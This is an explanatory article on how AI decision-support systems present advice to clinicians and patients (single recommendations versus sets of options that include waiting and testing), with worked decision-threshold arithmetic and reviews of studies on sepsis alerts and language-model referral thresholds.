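# Option-based advice from AI decision-support systems: acting, waiting and gathering information

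## What an AI adviser can show the person who decides

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person choose what to do but leaves the choice to that person. Examples include hospital software that warns of a dangerous drug combination and a chatbot that somebody asks whether to see a doctor. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) define advice as communication about a person's future action, with a real or apparent intent to guide it. They distinguish such advisers from programs that act on their own, including those that act unless a human overseer steps in.

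Two systems with equally accurate estimates can advise differently. One may recommend a single action, while another may give option-based advice, which sets out several actions with the benefits and drawbacks of each, with or without identifying the best one.

### One patient, five forms of advice

Suppose a 67-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse. She may have sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs, or she may have a milder infection that will pass. A program estimates from her record that the chance of sepsis is 30%. It could present that estimate to her physician in any of five forms.

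| Form | What the physician sees |
|---|---|
| Fact or warning sign | "Breathing rate up from 18 to 26 a minute in two hours." |
| Risk score | "Chance of sepsis: 30%." |
| Set of options with costs | "Antibiotics now: early treatment if she has sepsis, side effects for nothing if she has no infection that needs them. Blood test first: a clearer picture in an hour, and an hour's treatment lost if she has sepsis. Watch and re-examine in an hour: no drug and no needle, the same hour lost, and less learned." |
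| Recommendation | "Antibiotics now are the best course for this patient." |
| Instruction | "Start antibiotics now." |

The fact and the risk score are both descriptive advice, which reports a fact, a risk or a warning sign without naming an action. A recommendation names one course as best and leaves the physician free to decline it. An instruction tells the physician to take one action at once. The last two rows look almost alike in print, and a physician can refuse either, but an instruction leaves little time to consider whether to refuse.

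The estimate is 30% in every row, but the rows differ in how much of the judging the program's designers have already done. A physician who sees only "30%" has to decide whether that is high enough to treat. "Start antibiotics now" gives the physician someone else's answer, which includes a view of how bad a missed case of sepsis is compared with a needless course of drugs. The set of options shows the physician that comparison.

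Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built something close to this table. They trained one model on the records of intensive-care patients with suspected sepsis, used it to find the 100 past patients most like the one under review, and displayed the result in seven ways. The simplest screen only recommended a treatment. Another showed which of the patient's features were unusual, and another gave a risk, such as the chance that the patient would be on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) after 12 hours. A more elaborate screen let the physician pick a treatment plan and see the risk among similar patients who had received it, along with how often past clinicians had chosen it.

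In one case, a woman in her fifties had low blood pressure that could have come from sepsis, a failing liver, or both. One physician read a model's estimate that she had a 50% chance of needing vasopressors, and decided to give a little fluid and see how she responded. Another physician was told that, according to the same model, the most favourable plan was to give neither fluids nor vasopressors. This physician disagreed and wanted to give vasopressors immediately. Two physicians are too few to show that the form of the advice caused the different decisions, but the case illustrates how differently one model's output can read depending on how it is presented.

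The form of the advice can affect how US regulators treat the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria, one of which depends on what the user sees. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program for clinicians can satisfy that criterion with a list of treatment options, even a ranked one. A program that gives a specific "output or directive" fails it, and so does an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The 2022 version classed software as a device if it gave a single selected solution instead of a list, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The agency now intends not to enforce device requirements on such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)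 Software Guidance* (2026) describes this change as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

### Acting, waiting and finding out more

A physician in an emergency department can treat now, wait and reassess later, or first get more information, for example by ordering a test. Advice that lists only treatments leaves out the other two options. If a screen offers "Give antibiotics" and "Give antibiotics and fluids", a physician who picks one of them has given up the option of not treating yet, perhaps without noticing.

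In sepsis, acting, waiting and gathering more information are all real options. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) puts the rise in the risk of death at 4–7% for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. But a single figure covers very different patients. *Integrating Precision Sepsis Risk Stratification Into Systems-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes a study across several hospitals that used two deep-learning models to sort patients by risk. Antibiotics were strongly associated with survival among the patients at highest risk. Among those with merely possible sepsis and a low risk of shock, modest delays were not associated with extra deaths. These associations cannot prove that waiting is safe for the woman with the fever, but they do mean an adviser ought to mention the option of looking again in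 an hour.

Gathering more information also takes time. A blood culture, the standard test for sepsis, takes at least eight hours, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues consider most likely too late for a patient who has sepsis (*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, 2023). They interviewed six clinicians about the Epic sepsis model, a widely used alarm built into hospital records. It computes a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a set level, and the clinician can agree, disagree or dismiss the alert. The clinicians found it useless or even saw it as a rival. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the alert addressing only the final diagnosis, when much of a clinician's work on sepsis is forming a hypothesis and deciding which tests to order. So they built a prototype, SepsisLab, that shows how uncertain its prediction is and lists the missing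 laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians who tried it responded well, which is a reason to study the idea further but is not yet evidence of how patients would fare.

Treating a patient can also be a way to gather information. The physician who gave a little fluid to see what happened was doing something Sivaraman and colleagues often saw in intensive care, and one clinician told them that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". A menu that lists treatments and tests separately would have no good place for an option that is both.

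It also matters which courses of action the screen mentions. For another patient in the same study, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid from the body) considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only 1 of the 6 physicians who worked without AI considered them. The groups are small and the physicians saw different screens, but the gap is wide. Listing an option pushes physicians slightly towards it, and they may never think of one that the designer left off, including waiting.

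### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers were asking how much of a decision to hand to a machine long before there were chatbots. The best-known answer goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. They proposed a ladder of ten levels, with a person in charge at the bottom and a computer in charge at the top. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded it in 2000, and researchers today mostly use their version, in which the lower rungs are about options:

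- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At level 2 it offers every alternative.
- At level 3 it narrows the alternatives to a few.
- At level 4 it suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action.
- From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ in whether the person hears about it afterwards.

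Current systems are at different levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that 20 of 36 visual analytics systems, in which a person explores data through interactive charts, offered a few options. Systems in explainable AI research, which show reasons for their output, tend to offer a single answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes many that only let users agree or disagree with one recommendation, which is level 4.

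The ladder is a coarse way to judge advice. It sorts systems by how many alternatives they offer and by who acts, but it doesn't account for the downsides of each alternative or whether waiting is one of them. A bare list of five antibiotics is level 3, and so is the set of options in the table above. A calm recommendation and an urgent instruction are both level 4, because in each case the computer suggests one thing and the person does it. A risk score has no obvious level, because it gives some help but doesn't offer an alternative. Parasuraman and his co-authors addressed this problem by treating the analysis of information as a separate task with its own degree of automation, and a risk score belongs there.

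### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is ignoring advice that is right. Much of the research calls over-reliance automation bias. The FDA's use of that term includes both errors of commission, where a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

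An AI adviser's omissions are easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent check of the Epic sepsis model, which found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two of every three sepsis cases, and 88 of every 100 alerts were false. A physician who treated every patient it flagged and no others would miss most sepsis cases and treat many patients unnecessarily.

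Ignoring alerts can also harm patients, at least when the alerts are good. The same review covers TREWS, another sepsis warning system, which researchers studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Some of that gap may come from differences between the patients, since clinicians do not choose at random which alerts to answer.

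People may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and nobody can assume in advance which mistake they will make. Baines and colleagues found that past errors tend to count more heavily against AI advisers than against human ones, which would push people towards ignoring good advice. The survey of explainable AI found conflicting results in studies of yes-or-no systems on whether experts show automation bias at all. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the bias in 2010 to the way people divide limited attention. If they are right, it should be worst when people are busiest. The FDA also holds that urgency increases the bias, because the user has no time to consider anything else.

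A sound design aim is for the person and the system to decide better together than either would alone. Reducing over-reliance is not enough, because a designer could do that by making people distrust the system altogether. Sheridan, in a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), called it "silly" to treat human intelligence and automation as mutually exclusive, and held that some combination of the two does better than either by itself. That won't be true of every pairing, but it is a good standard for judging them. Suppose a physician alone judges 80 of 100 cases correctly and a program alone judges 85. If the two together reach 83, the advice has helped the physician, but the patients would have done better if the physician had always followed the program. If they reach 90, each must be catching some of the other's errors.

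Correct diagnoses are still only part of the result, because tests, delays and needless drugs all have drawbacks. In *From AUC to Action*, a letter from an emergency department, Kshatri (2026) argues that hospitals should judge a sepsis alert by whether it changes care safely, for instance by getting appropriate antibiotics to patients sooner without more overtreatment. The letter cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies and 19,580 patients in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This result is encouraging for alerts in general, but it doesn't show whether a different form of advice, built on the same predictions, would have done better or worse.

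### Alarms and chatbots

A sepsis alarm monitors for one danger, using data its designers chose. It goes off without anyone asking, and the person who receives it is a trained clinician with the patient close by. Someone at home with the same fever has to think of asking a chatbot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) assigns its lowest level of autonomy to assistants that mostly stay in the background until the user calls on them. The chatbot may then have only what the person typed to go on, and the person may not know that a breathing rate is worth mentioning. Unlike most alarms, though, a chatbot can ask for missing information.

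According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, chatbots also differ from older automated advice in that they can advise on many subjects and give fluent explanations that make their advice more credible. The form of their advice is less fixed too. An alarm's designers set its form once, while a single chatbot reply may contain a fact about fevers, a rough idea of the risk, a few things to try, a recommendation among them and an instruction to call an ambulance if the lips turn blue. The FDA's allowance for lists of options covers only software for health professionals. Software that makes such recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk products.

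People who design alarms or train chatbots therefore have to decide what form the advice should take, and whether to withhold a single recommendation even when the system could make one. They also have to decide how urgent a danger must be before the system gives an instruction instead of options. Both decisions depend on whether the form of advice changes what people decide. If it doesn't, the physician would have treated the woman with the fever in much the same way after seeing any row of the table.

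## Working out the costs of acting, waiting and finding out more

Whether a 30% chance of sepsis is high enough to treat depends on how much treatment helps a patient who has sepsis and how much it harms one who doesn't. Those two quantities are enough to work out when treating is better than doing nothing. Working out when to test first also requires knowing the test's accuracy, its cost, and what the patient loses by waiting for the result.

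This section's example is a fictional patient who may have a bacterial infection. Treatment improves the outcome by 20 points if the patient has the infection, but its side effects make the outcome 5 points worse if they don't. A point might stand for a week of good health or a sum of money. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter for physicians, any unit will do as long as benefit and harm are both measured in it.

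### The action threshold

The benefit of treatment is B, its harm is H and the probability of disease is p. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) define B as the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and H as the difference that avoiding treatment makes to a patient who doesn't. Both compare treating a patient with leaving the same patient alone, so doing nothing scores zero. That zero is only a baseline, and an untreated patient with the infection may still do very badly.

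A physician who treats now gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p:

Value of treating now = pB − (1 − p)H

Treating and doing nothing are equally good when this equals zero, which happens at

p = H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

This is the action threshold. Acting is better than not acting when the probability of the danger is above it. In the example, the threshold is 5/25, or 20%. At that probability, the expected gains and losses from treatment are equal. If 100 patients each have a 20% chance of infection, treating them all gains 20 × 20 = 400 points for those who have it and loses 80 × 5 = 400 points for those who don't.

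The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, and is 50% when the two are equal. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* suggests that it may be below 10% for antibiotics against pneumonia, which are safe and work well. The chapter also describes patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung who are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clotting) for such a patient at a probability of 5 to 10%. At that level, at least nine in ten of the patients they treat have no clot. Treating at 10% is still right if missing a clot is at least nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

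### The testing range

The action threshold assumes that the physician must decide whether to treat using only present knowledge. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of a test and derives two threshold probabilities of disease. Below the lower threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper threshold, the physician should treat without testing. Between the two, it is best to test and let the result decide whether to treat.

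Suppose a test for the infection has a sensitivity of 0.9, so that 90% of patients who have the infection test positive. Its specificity is 0.8, so 80% of those without the infection test negative and the other 20% get a false alarm. The test itself costs 0.5 points in discomfort and expense. If the physician treats only after a positive result, and the result arrives at once, then

Value of testing first = p × 0.9 × 20 − (1 − p) × 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = 19p − 1.5

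Treating now is worth 25p − 5 in the same terms. Testing overtakes doing nothing where 19p − 1.5 = 0, at about 7.9%. Treating now overtakes testing where 25p − 5 = 19p − 1.5, at about 58.3%. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and c for the cost of the test, the general formulas are:

Lower limit = [(1 − Sp)H + c] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

Upper limit = [Sp × H − c] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

The action threshold of 20% lies inside this range. A program that used only the threshold would recommend treating a patient at 25% and not treating one at 15%, when both should be tested. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the same change in rural Burkina Faso. Without a test, fever alone justifies treating a child for malaria where the disease is common. Once a rapid test is available, the physician first has to decide whether to use it.

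Some published versions of the formulas leave out c. Those on Medical Algorithms, a website of clinical calculators, assume that the test carries no direct risk to the patient and include no term for its cost. With the numbers above, they give a range of 5.3% to 66.7%. A program that used them would order the test for a patient at 6% or 60%, where the test's cost exceeds its benefit.

### What information is worth

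The value of information is how much learning something before deciding improves the expected result. For a patient at 25%, the best choice without a test is to treat, which is worth 1.25 points. If the test were free and instant, testing first would be worth 3.75 points. The information is therefore worth 2.5 points, or 2 after subtracting 0.5 for the test.

Among 200 such patients, 50 have the infection and 150 do not. Compared with treating everybody, testing spares 120 healthy people a needless course of drugs, which saves 600 points, but misses five people who have the infection, which loses 100. The net gain is 500 points, which gives the 2.5 points per patient. A perfect test would gain 3.75 points per patient, so a test whose drawbacks exceed that is not worth doing, however accurate it is.

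A test has no value if its result cannot change the decision. If the patient's probability of infection is 70%, a positive result raises it to 91% and a negative one lowers it to 23%. Both are above the action threshold, so the physician should treat either way, and the test only adds cost. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the real example of a man with typical angina (chest pain on exertion), who has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. A positive exercise test would raise that to 98% and a negative one would lower it to 76%, but most physicians would start medical treatment at probabilities well below 76%.

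This is easy to get wrong in software, because a test can shift a probability a long way without affecting what anyone should do, or shift it slightly and change the right action. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) describes ACTMED, a method that uses a language model to simulate the likely results of each available test. It orders another test only if at least one is likely to shift the current belief meaningfully, and it judges confidence against a threshold of 50%. That threshold suits a choice in which benefit and harm are equal. In the infection example, a positive result raises the patient's probability of infection from 10% to 33%, which crosses the action threshold of 20% and should change the treatment, but stays below 50%.

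When several tests are available in sequence, the physician must choose again after each one. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) describes this as a calculation that works backwards from the last test. At each stage, the value of continuing assumes that the physician will make the best choice at every later stage. Foo and Chang applied a simplified version to four sets of patient records and treated a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm in three of them.

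A test can improve predictions without improving decisions enough to justify its cost. In the records of 303 heart patients, imaging after an exercise test improved the model's ranking of patients by risk from 0.861 to 0.898, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008, for an added cost of 0.04, so it was better to stop after the exercise test. In a set of 569 breast biopsies, the fullest review reduced the loss from 0.154 to 0.086 for an added cost of 0.03, so it was well worth doing. Foo and Chang chose the test costs for illustration, so a cardiologist shouldn't base a stopping rule on them.

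### The cost of delay

So far we have assumed that the test result arrives at once. But a blood culture takes hours, and an infection can get worse in that time. If an action turns out to be needed, the cost of delay is what is lost by taking it later.

Suppose late treatment loses 6 of the 20 points. The loss falls on patients who have the infection and test positive, because they get the drug eventually but would have done better with it earlier. Patients whom the test misses lose the full 20 points, as before. The value of testing first is now

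p × 0.9 × 14 − (1 − p) × 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = 13.6p − 1.5

Testing is best between 11.0% and 30.7%. With d for the points that late treatment loses, the two limits become:

Lower limit = [(1 − Sp)H + c] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se(B − d)]

Upper limit = [Sp × H − c] / [Sp × H + B − Se(B − d)]

| Points lost if treatment comes late | Testing first is best between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% and 58.3% |
| 6 | 11.0% and 30.7% |
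| 12 | 18.3% and 20.8% |
| 13 | no probability |

The range shrinks mostly from the top, because a patient at 50% probably needs the drug and has a lot to lose by waiting for it, while a patient at 8% probably doesn't need it at all. When the loss passes about 12.8 points, both limits have reached the action threshold and the range vanishes, so the physician must again choose between treating and doing nothing. A designer can use that point to decide when an instruction should replace a set of options.

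### Four options for one patient

Waiting also belongs in the comparison. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* counts both testing and watching how an illness develops as ways of getting information, and the same arithmetic covers both. Suppose the physician can re-examine the patient at no charge after the same delay as the test, and that the examination picks up 60% of infections and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy patients. For a patient with a 25% chance of infection, the four options compare as follows.

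| Option | Value if late treatment loses 6 | Value if late treatment loses 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Test first | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| Wait and re-examine | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

With a loss of 6, testing is best. Compared with treating now, the information adds 2.5 points, the delay subtracts 1.35 and the test itself subtracts 0.5, so testing is better by 0.65 points. With a loss of 12, the delay subtracts 2.7 points, which is more than the information adds, so the physician should treat now.

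Several of these gaps are small. With a loss of 6, testing beats waiting by less than 0.2 points, so a patient who particularly dreads needles might reasonably prefer to wait. At a probability of 30%, as for the woman with the fever, the same point values would put testing and treating now close to a tie, at 2.58 and 2.50.

Whether an option is best also depends on which others are available. With a delay loss of 6 points and no re-examination available, testing is best from 11.0% upwards. If re-examination is available, waiting is best between about 5.6% and 21.3%, and testing is best only from there to 30.7%. A delay loss of 13 rules out the test, but waiting is still best for some patients because the re-examination adds no loss of its own and gives fewer false alarms. Waiting stops being best for any patient only when the delay loss passes about 16.7. To determine whether there is time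 to find out more, a designer has to check every way of finding out, including those that add little or no loss of their own.

Formal models of decisions often leave out waiting and simple ways of finding out more. Wellman and Heckerman (1987), in *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning*, observed that analysts often modeled a biopsy but usually left out asking the patient a question. Waiting is technically awkward to include, they argued, because much of its benefit comes from not having to plan for events that never happen. Still, waiting is worth the 1.73 points only if someone re-examines the situation later. If no time is set for that, waiting is the same as doing nothing and is worth 0.

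### Irreversible choices

Waiting can be valuable even when an action looks good on average. Suppose an action gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise. Acting now is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average, which is better than never acting. But if the person can learn how the action would turn out by waiting, and waiting reduces the gain from 10 points to 9, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points, because the person won't act if the outcome would be bad.

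In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that when nobody yet knows how much a natural area is worth, the cost of building on it should include the lost chance to use better knowledge later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory gives up the option of waiting for news about the market, so the factory has to be worth more than it costs to build, by at least the value of that option.

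The argument for waiting is weaker if the person can reverse the act. Suppose they would discover a mistake in time and could undo it with a loss of 1 point. Acting now then gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, so its expected value is 5.6, compared with 5.4 for waiting. The two options are equal if undoing the act loses 1.5 points, and waiting is better if it loses more.

Starting antibiotics, unlike removing an organ, is a decision physicians can later change. This suggests a fifth option for the patient with the possible infection: start the drug, run the test at the same time, and stop the drug if the result is negative. Suppose a short course does an uninfected patient 1 point of harm instead of 5, and an infected patient gains nothing if a false negative leads the physician to stop. If the probability of infection is 25%, this option is worth 4.5 − 0.75 − 0.6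 − 0.5 = 2.65 points, compared with 1.9 for testing first. It avoids the harm of delay and still uses the test result, provided that the drug doesn't make the test less accurate.

### Where the benefits and harms come from

The formulas are simple, but the inputs are hard to get right, and an error in one can change the advice even when the estimate of the risk is perfectly accurate. In the example, if the harm of needless treatment were 2.5 points instead of 5, treating the patient at 25% now would be best. If it were 10, waiting would be best.

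Clinical trials can help estimate the benefits and harms of acting. Djulbegovic and colleagues analysed a trial of rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, in patients who had already had a blood clot. In the trial, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. They estimated the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot without treatment exceeds 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%.

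But patients do not all think a bleed is as bad as a clot. On average they rate a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. These thresholds differ about twentyfold and all come from the same trial, so building a program that uses one of them for everybody means deciding for patients how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

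The same paper warns that it is easy to count the risk of another clot twice. The basic formula treats the probability of disease and the benefit of treatment as separate quantities, but here the "disease" is another clot, which is also what the drug prevents. Entering the clot risk in both places gives a threshold of 83%, at which almost no one would get the drug.

Even for one treatment, different methods can give very different thresholds. Guidelines recommend drugs that prevent clots for hospital patients at "high risk" but don't specify what probability counts as high. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, used several methods to set this threshold, with data from 10 Cleveland Clinic hospitals. A decision model put it at 0.3% when it counted only health effects, and at 1.0% when it also included financial costs. Every patient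 in the sample counts as high risk at 0.3%, but only 30% do at 1.0%. The physicians' prescribing implied a threshold of 1.25%, but when the researchers asked 214 physicians directly, the median answer was 5%. An AI adviser that used the survey answer would therefore recommend the drugs to fewer patients than one that used the threshold implied by prescribing.

Another approach is to have a group weigh the harms. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate students, most of them physicians, to list everything that could go wrong if they acted needlessly or failed to act. Each student then divided 100 points among those harms. The share given to the harms of needless action is the action threshold, which corresponds to H / (B + H). For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups arrived at about 50%, but when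 students decided about individual patients, their choices implied a threshold of 36%. For switching HIV patients to a second set of drugs, one group's threshold was 24% and another's was 46%, which fell to 42% after a second round. The method at least makes people say which harms they are counting, but they may still disagree.

### Physicians' own thresholds

Researchers can also infer thresholds from physicians' choices. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 clinicians descriptions of patients and randomly varied the probability of disease. The clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or accept the diagnosis. De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, used a similar method with Swiss and American general practitioners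 and defined each threshold as the probability at which half the physicians would go on to the next step.

| Condition | Physicians | Testing starts at | Treatment without testing starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza (Ebell, Locatelli and Senn) | US | 4.5% | 55% |
| Influenza | Swiss | 32% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack | US | 3.8% | 76% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Swiss | 0.7% | 58% |
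| Appendicitis (De Alencastro and colleagues) | both countries | 52% | 69% |
| Sore throat from streptococcal bacteria | both countries | 16% | 88% |

Chance could explain some of the differences between countries, but the gap in when physicians start testing for influenza is too large for that. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn suggest that differences between the health systems may explain it. The thresholds are more useful for predicting how physicians will respond to advice than as a standard for the advice itself, since American and Swiss patients with influenza are unlikely to differ that much in how much they would benefit from a test.

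Physicians are also poor at estimating the probabilities. In the study by De Alencastro and colleagues, only 29% of estimates for appendicitis and 39% for sore throat fell in the correct range, though the physicians' decisions usually agreed with recommendations. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a median estimate of 10% for breast cancer in a case where the evidence pointed to 0.2%. These errors are a good reason to let software estimate the risk, but physicians may have adjusted their habits to their own inflated estimates. A physician who treats whenever a disease "feels like 30%" may treat too few people once a program supplies accurate numbers.

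Physicians also don't always accept the formula when someone works it out for them. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, cases with a 50% chance of a clot in the lung. All but one would treat when the benefits clearly outweighed the harms. When the harms were larger, only 16 would, although the formula still favoured treatment. Models that included anticipated regret matched the physicians' choices better. Anticipated regret could be a bias that good advice should correct, or it could reflect a real harm that B and H left out.

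### Thresholds inside language models

A chatbot that tells someone whether to go to hospital is also applying a threshold, even if nobody chose one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another. From the answers, they calculated how much more weight each model gave to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary referral. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, for instance, the model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11. The models' default weightings varied widely, and the researchers concluded that clinicians could not easily have anticipated them.

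The study began with ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had identified only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. The researchers could not reproduce the service, so they used GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran it. When they told the model that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it correctly referred rose by roughly half, and unnecessary referrals did not increase. Much of the problem had been the model's threshold for referral rather than its medical knowledge.

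Telling a model the costs does not always make it respond to them correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four older models on 768 diabetes records, with three wordings of the costs. The models responded correctly to larger costs on both sides in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The newer models that Yamin and colleagues tested did better, especially when they reasoned before answering, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their decisions less than the prompt required.

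Most of the newer models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that the share of emergencies among cases they put at 30% was not close to 30%. Putting such numbers straight into the formulas would give the wrong advice. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, then have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases to find the cut-off at which that model's errors do the least harm overall. This works as long as the model ranks patients in roughly the right order, but the hospital has to repeat it if the relation between the model's estimates and patients' outcomes changes.

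## Choosing between a set of options and a single recommendation

For the patient with a 25% chance of infection, if late treatment loses 6 points, testing first is worth 1.90 points, waiting and re-examining 1.73, and treating now 1.25. A program that calculates these values could show the physician all three or just recommend the test. The recommendation is quicker to read, but it leaves out how close the other options came and which judgements made the test score highest.

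### Facts and values the system lacks

People often know things that the system advising them doesn't. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants, while the judge hears this defendant answer questions in court. The best decision would use both sources. If the algorithm only recommends jail, the judge can't tell whether its risk estimate was far above the threshold or barely above it, and so can't tell how much weight to give the defendant's answers.

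The system may not have information about what the person cares about. For instance, patients differ widely on how bad a bleed is compared with a blood clot. If a program only recommends an anticoagulant, the patient can't see what relative weight it gave the two.

But a patient's unknown values matter only if they would change the decision. Suppose a patient dreads side effects so much that needless treatment counts as 10 points of harm instead of 5. At a 25% chance of infection, the best option changes from testing to waiting. At 60%, treating now is worth 8 points and testing first is worth 6.3, so treatment is still best, and the program can recommend it without information about how the patient feels about side effects. People can also use their private facts and values to overrule a recommendation, which is easier if it comes with the assumptions behind it.

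### Accepting or dismissing an answer

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks the reader to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what the reader is thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative, but never recommends one. Most AI decision support works like Bluster, although just three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster when Miller surveyed the audience at a talk.

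A person who gets only a recommendation can do little except accept or reject it, and may accept a bad one or reject a good one. Designers hoped that explanations would help people tell the difference. In one study that Miller describes, an AI assistant recommended moves to expert board-game players. Many never really engaged with the recommendations or the explanations, and their decisions didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. In other experiments, explanations sometimes increased over-reliance.

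Miller's alternative is "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. If a physician suspects pneumonia, the program shows which findings support that diagnosis and which count against it. If the physician then considers a clot in the lung, the program does the same for that. The program may help to narrow down the possibilities and explain the trade-offs, but the physician chooses. An ordinary explanation would only give reasons for the program's own diagnosis. Miller thinks the evaluative approach suits the way experts already decide, which is to use intuition to pick out a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each one.

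People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller expects them to pay more attention when the evidence is about their own idea. This is plausible, but the preferences of an audience at a talk can't establish it. Someone could also ask only about a favourite option and skim the evidence against it. Researchers have since tested the approach in experiments. Miller recommends it only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. That excludes decisions in a busy emergency department and most of what people ask a chatbot.

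### When a recommendation changes what people want

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a recommendation can distort a decision even if the person knows exactly how accurate it is. One reason is that overruling it can expose the person to penalties. A physician who wrongly leaves a patient untreated against a program's advice may face an audit or blame that the same mistake would not have brought without the advice. A recommendation may also have a psychological effect by setting the point from which people count losses, which they tend to feel more strongly than equal gains.

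Their model starts with a person who wants the best outcome and weighs the two possible mistakes correctly. With the same 20 points of benefit and 5 of harm as before, that person's action threshold is 20%. The model then adds two personal costs:

- k is the extra cost to a physician who overrules a recommendation to treat, when the patient turns out to have the infection.
- m is the extra cost to a physician who overrules a recommendation not to treat, when the patient turns out not to have it.

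Using B and H again for the benefit and harm of treatment, the physician's threshold now depends on the recommendation:

Threshold after "treat" = H / (B + H + k)

Threshold after "don't treat" = (H + m) / (B + H + m)

If k is 15 points, a recommendation to treat lowers the threshold from 20% to 12.5%. If m is 5 points, a recommendation not to treat raises it to 33%. These thresholds apply to the physician's own estimate of the chance of infection, after taking account of everything the recommendation reveals. So a physician who is advised to treat, examines the patient and puts the chance of infection at 15% will still treat, although treatment loses 1.25 points on average. One who is advised not to treat and puts the chance at 30% will not treat, although treatment would gain 2.5 points on average. In both cases, the physician fails to act on something they noticed and the program missed.

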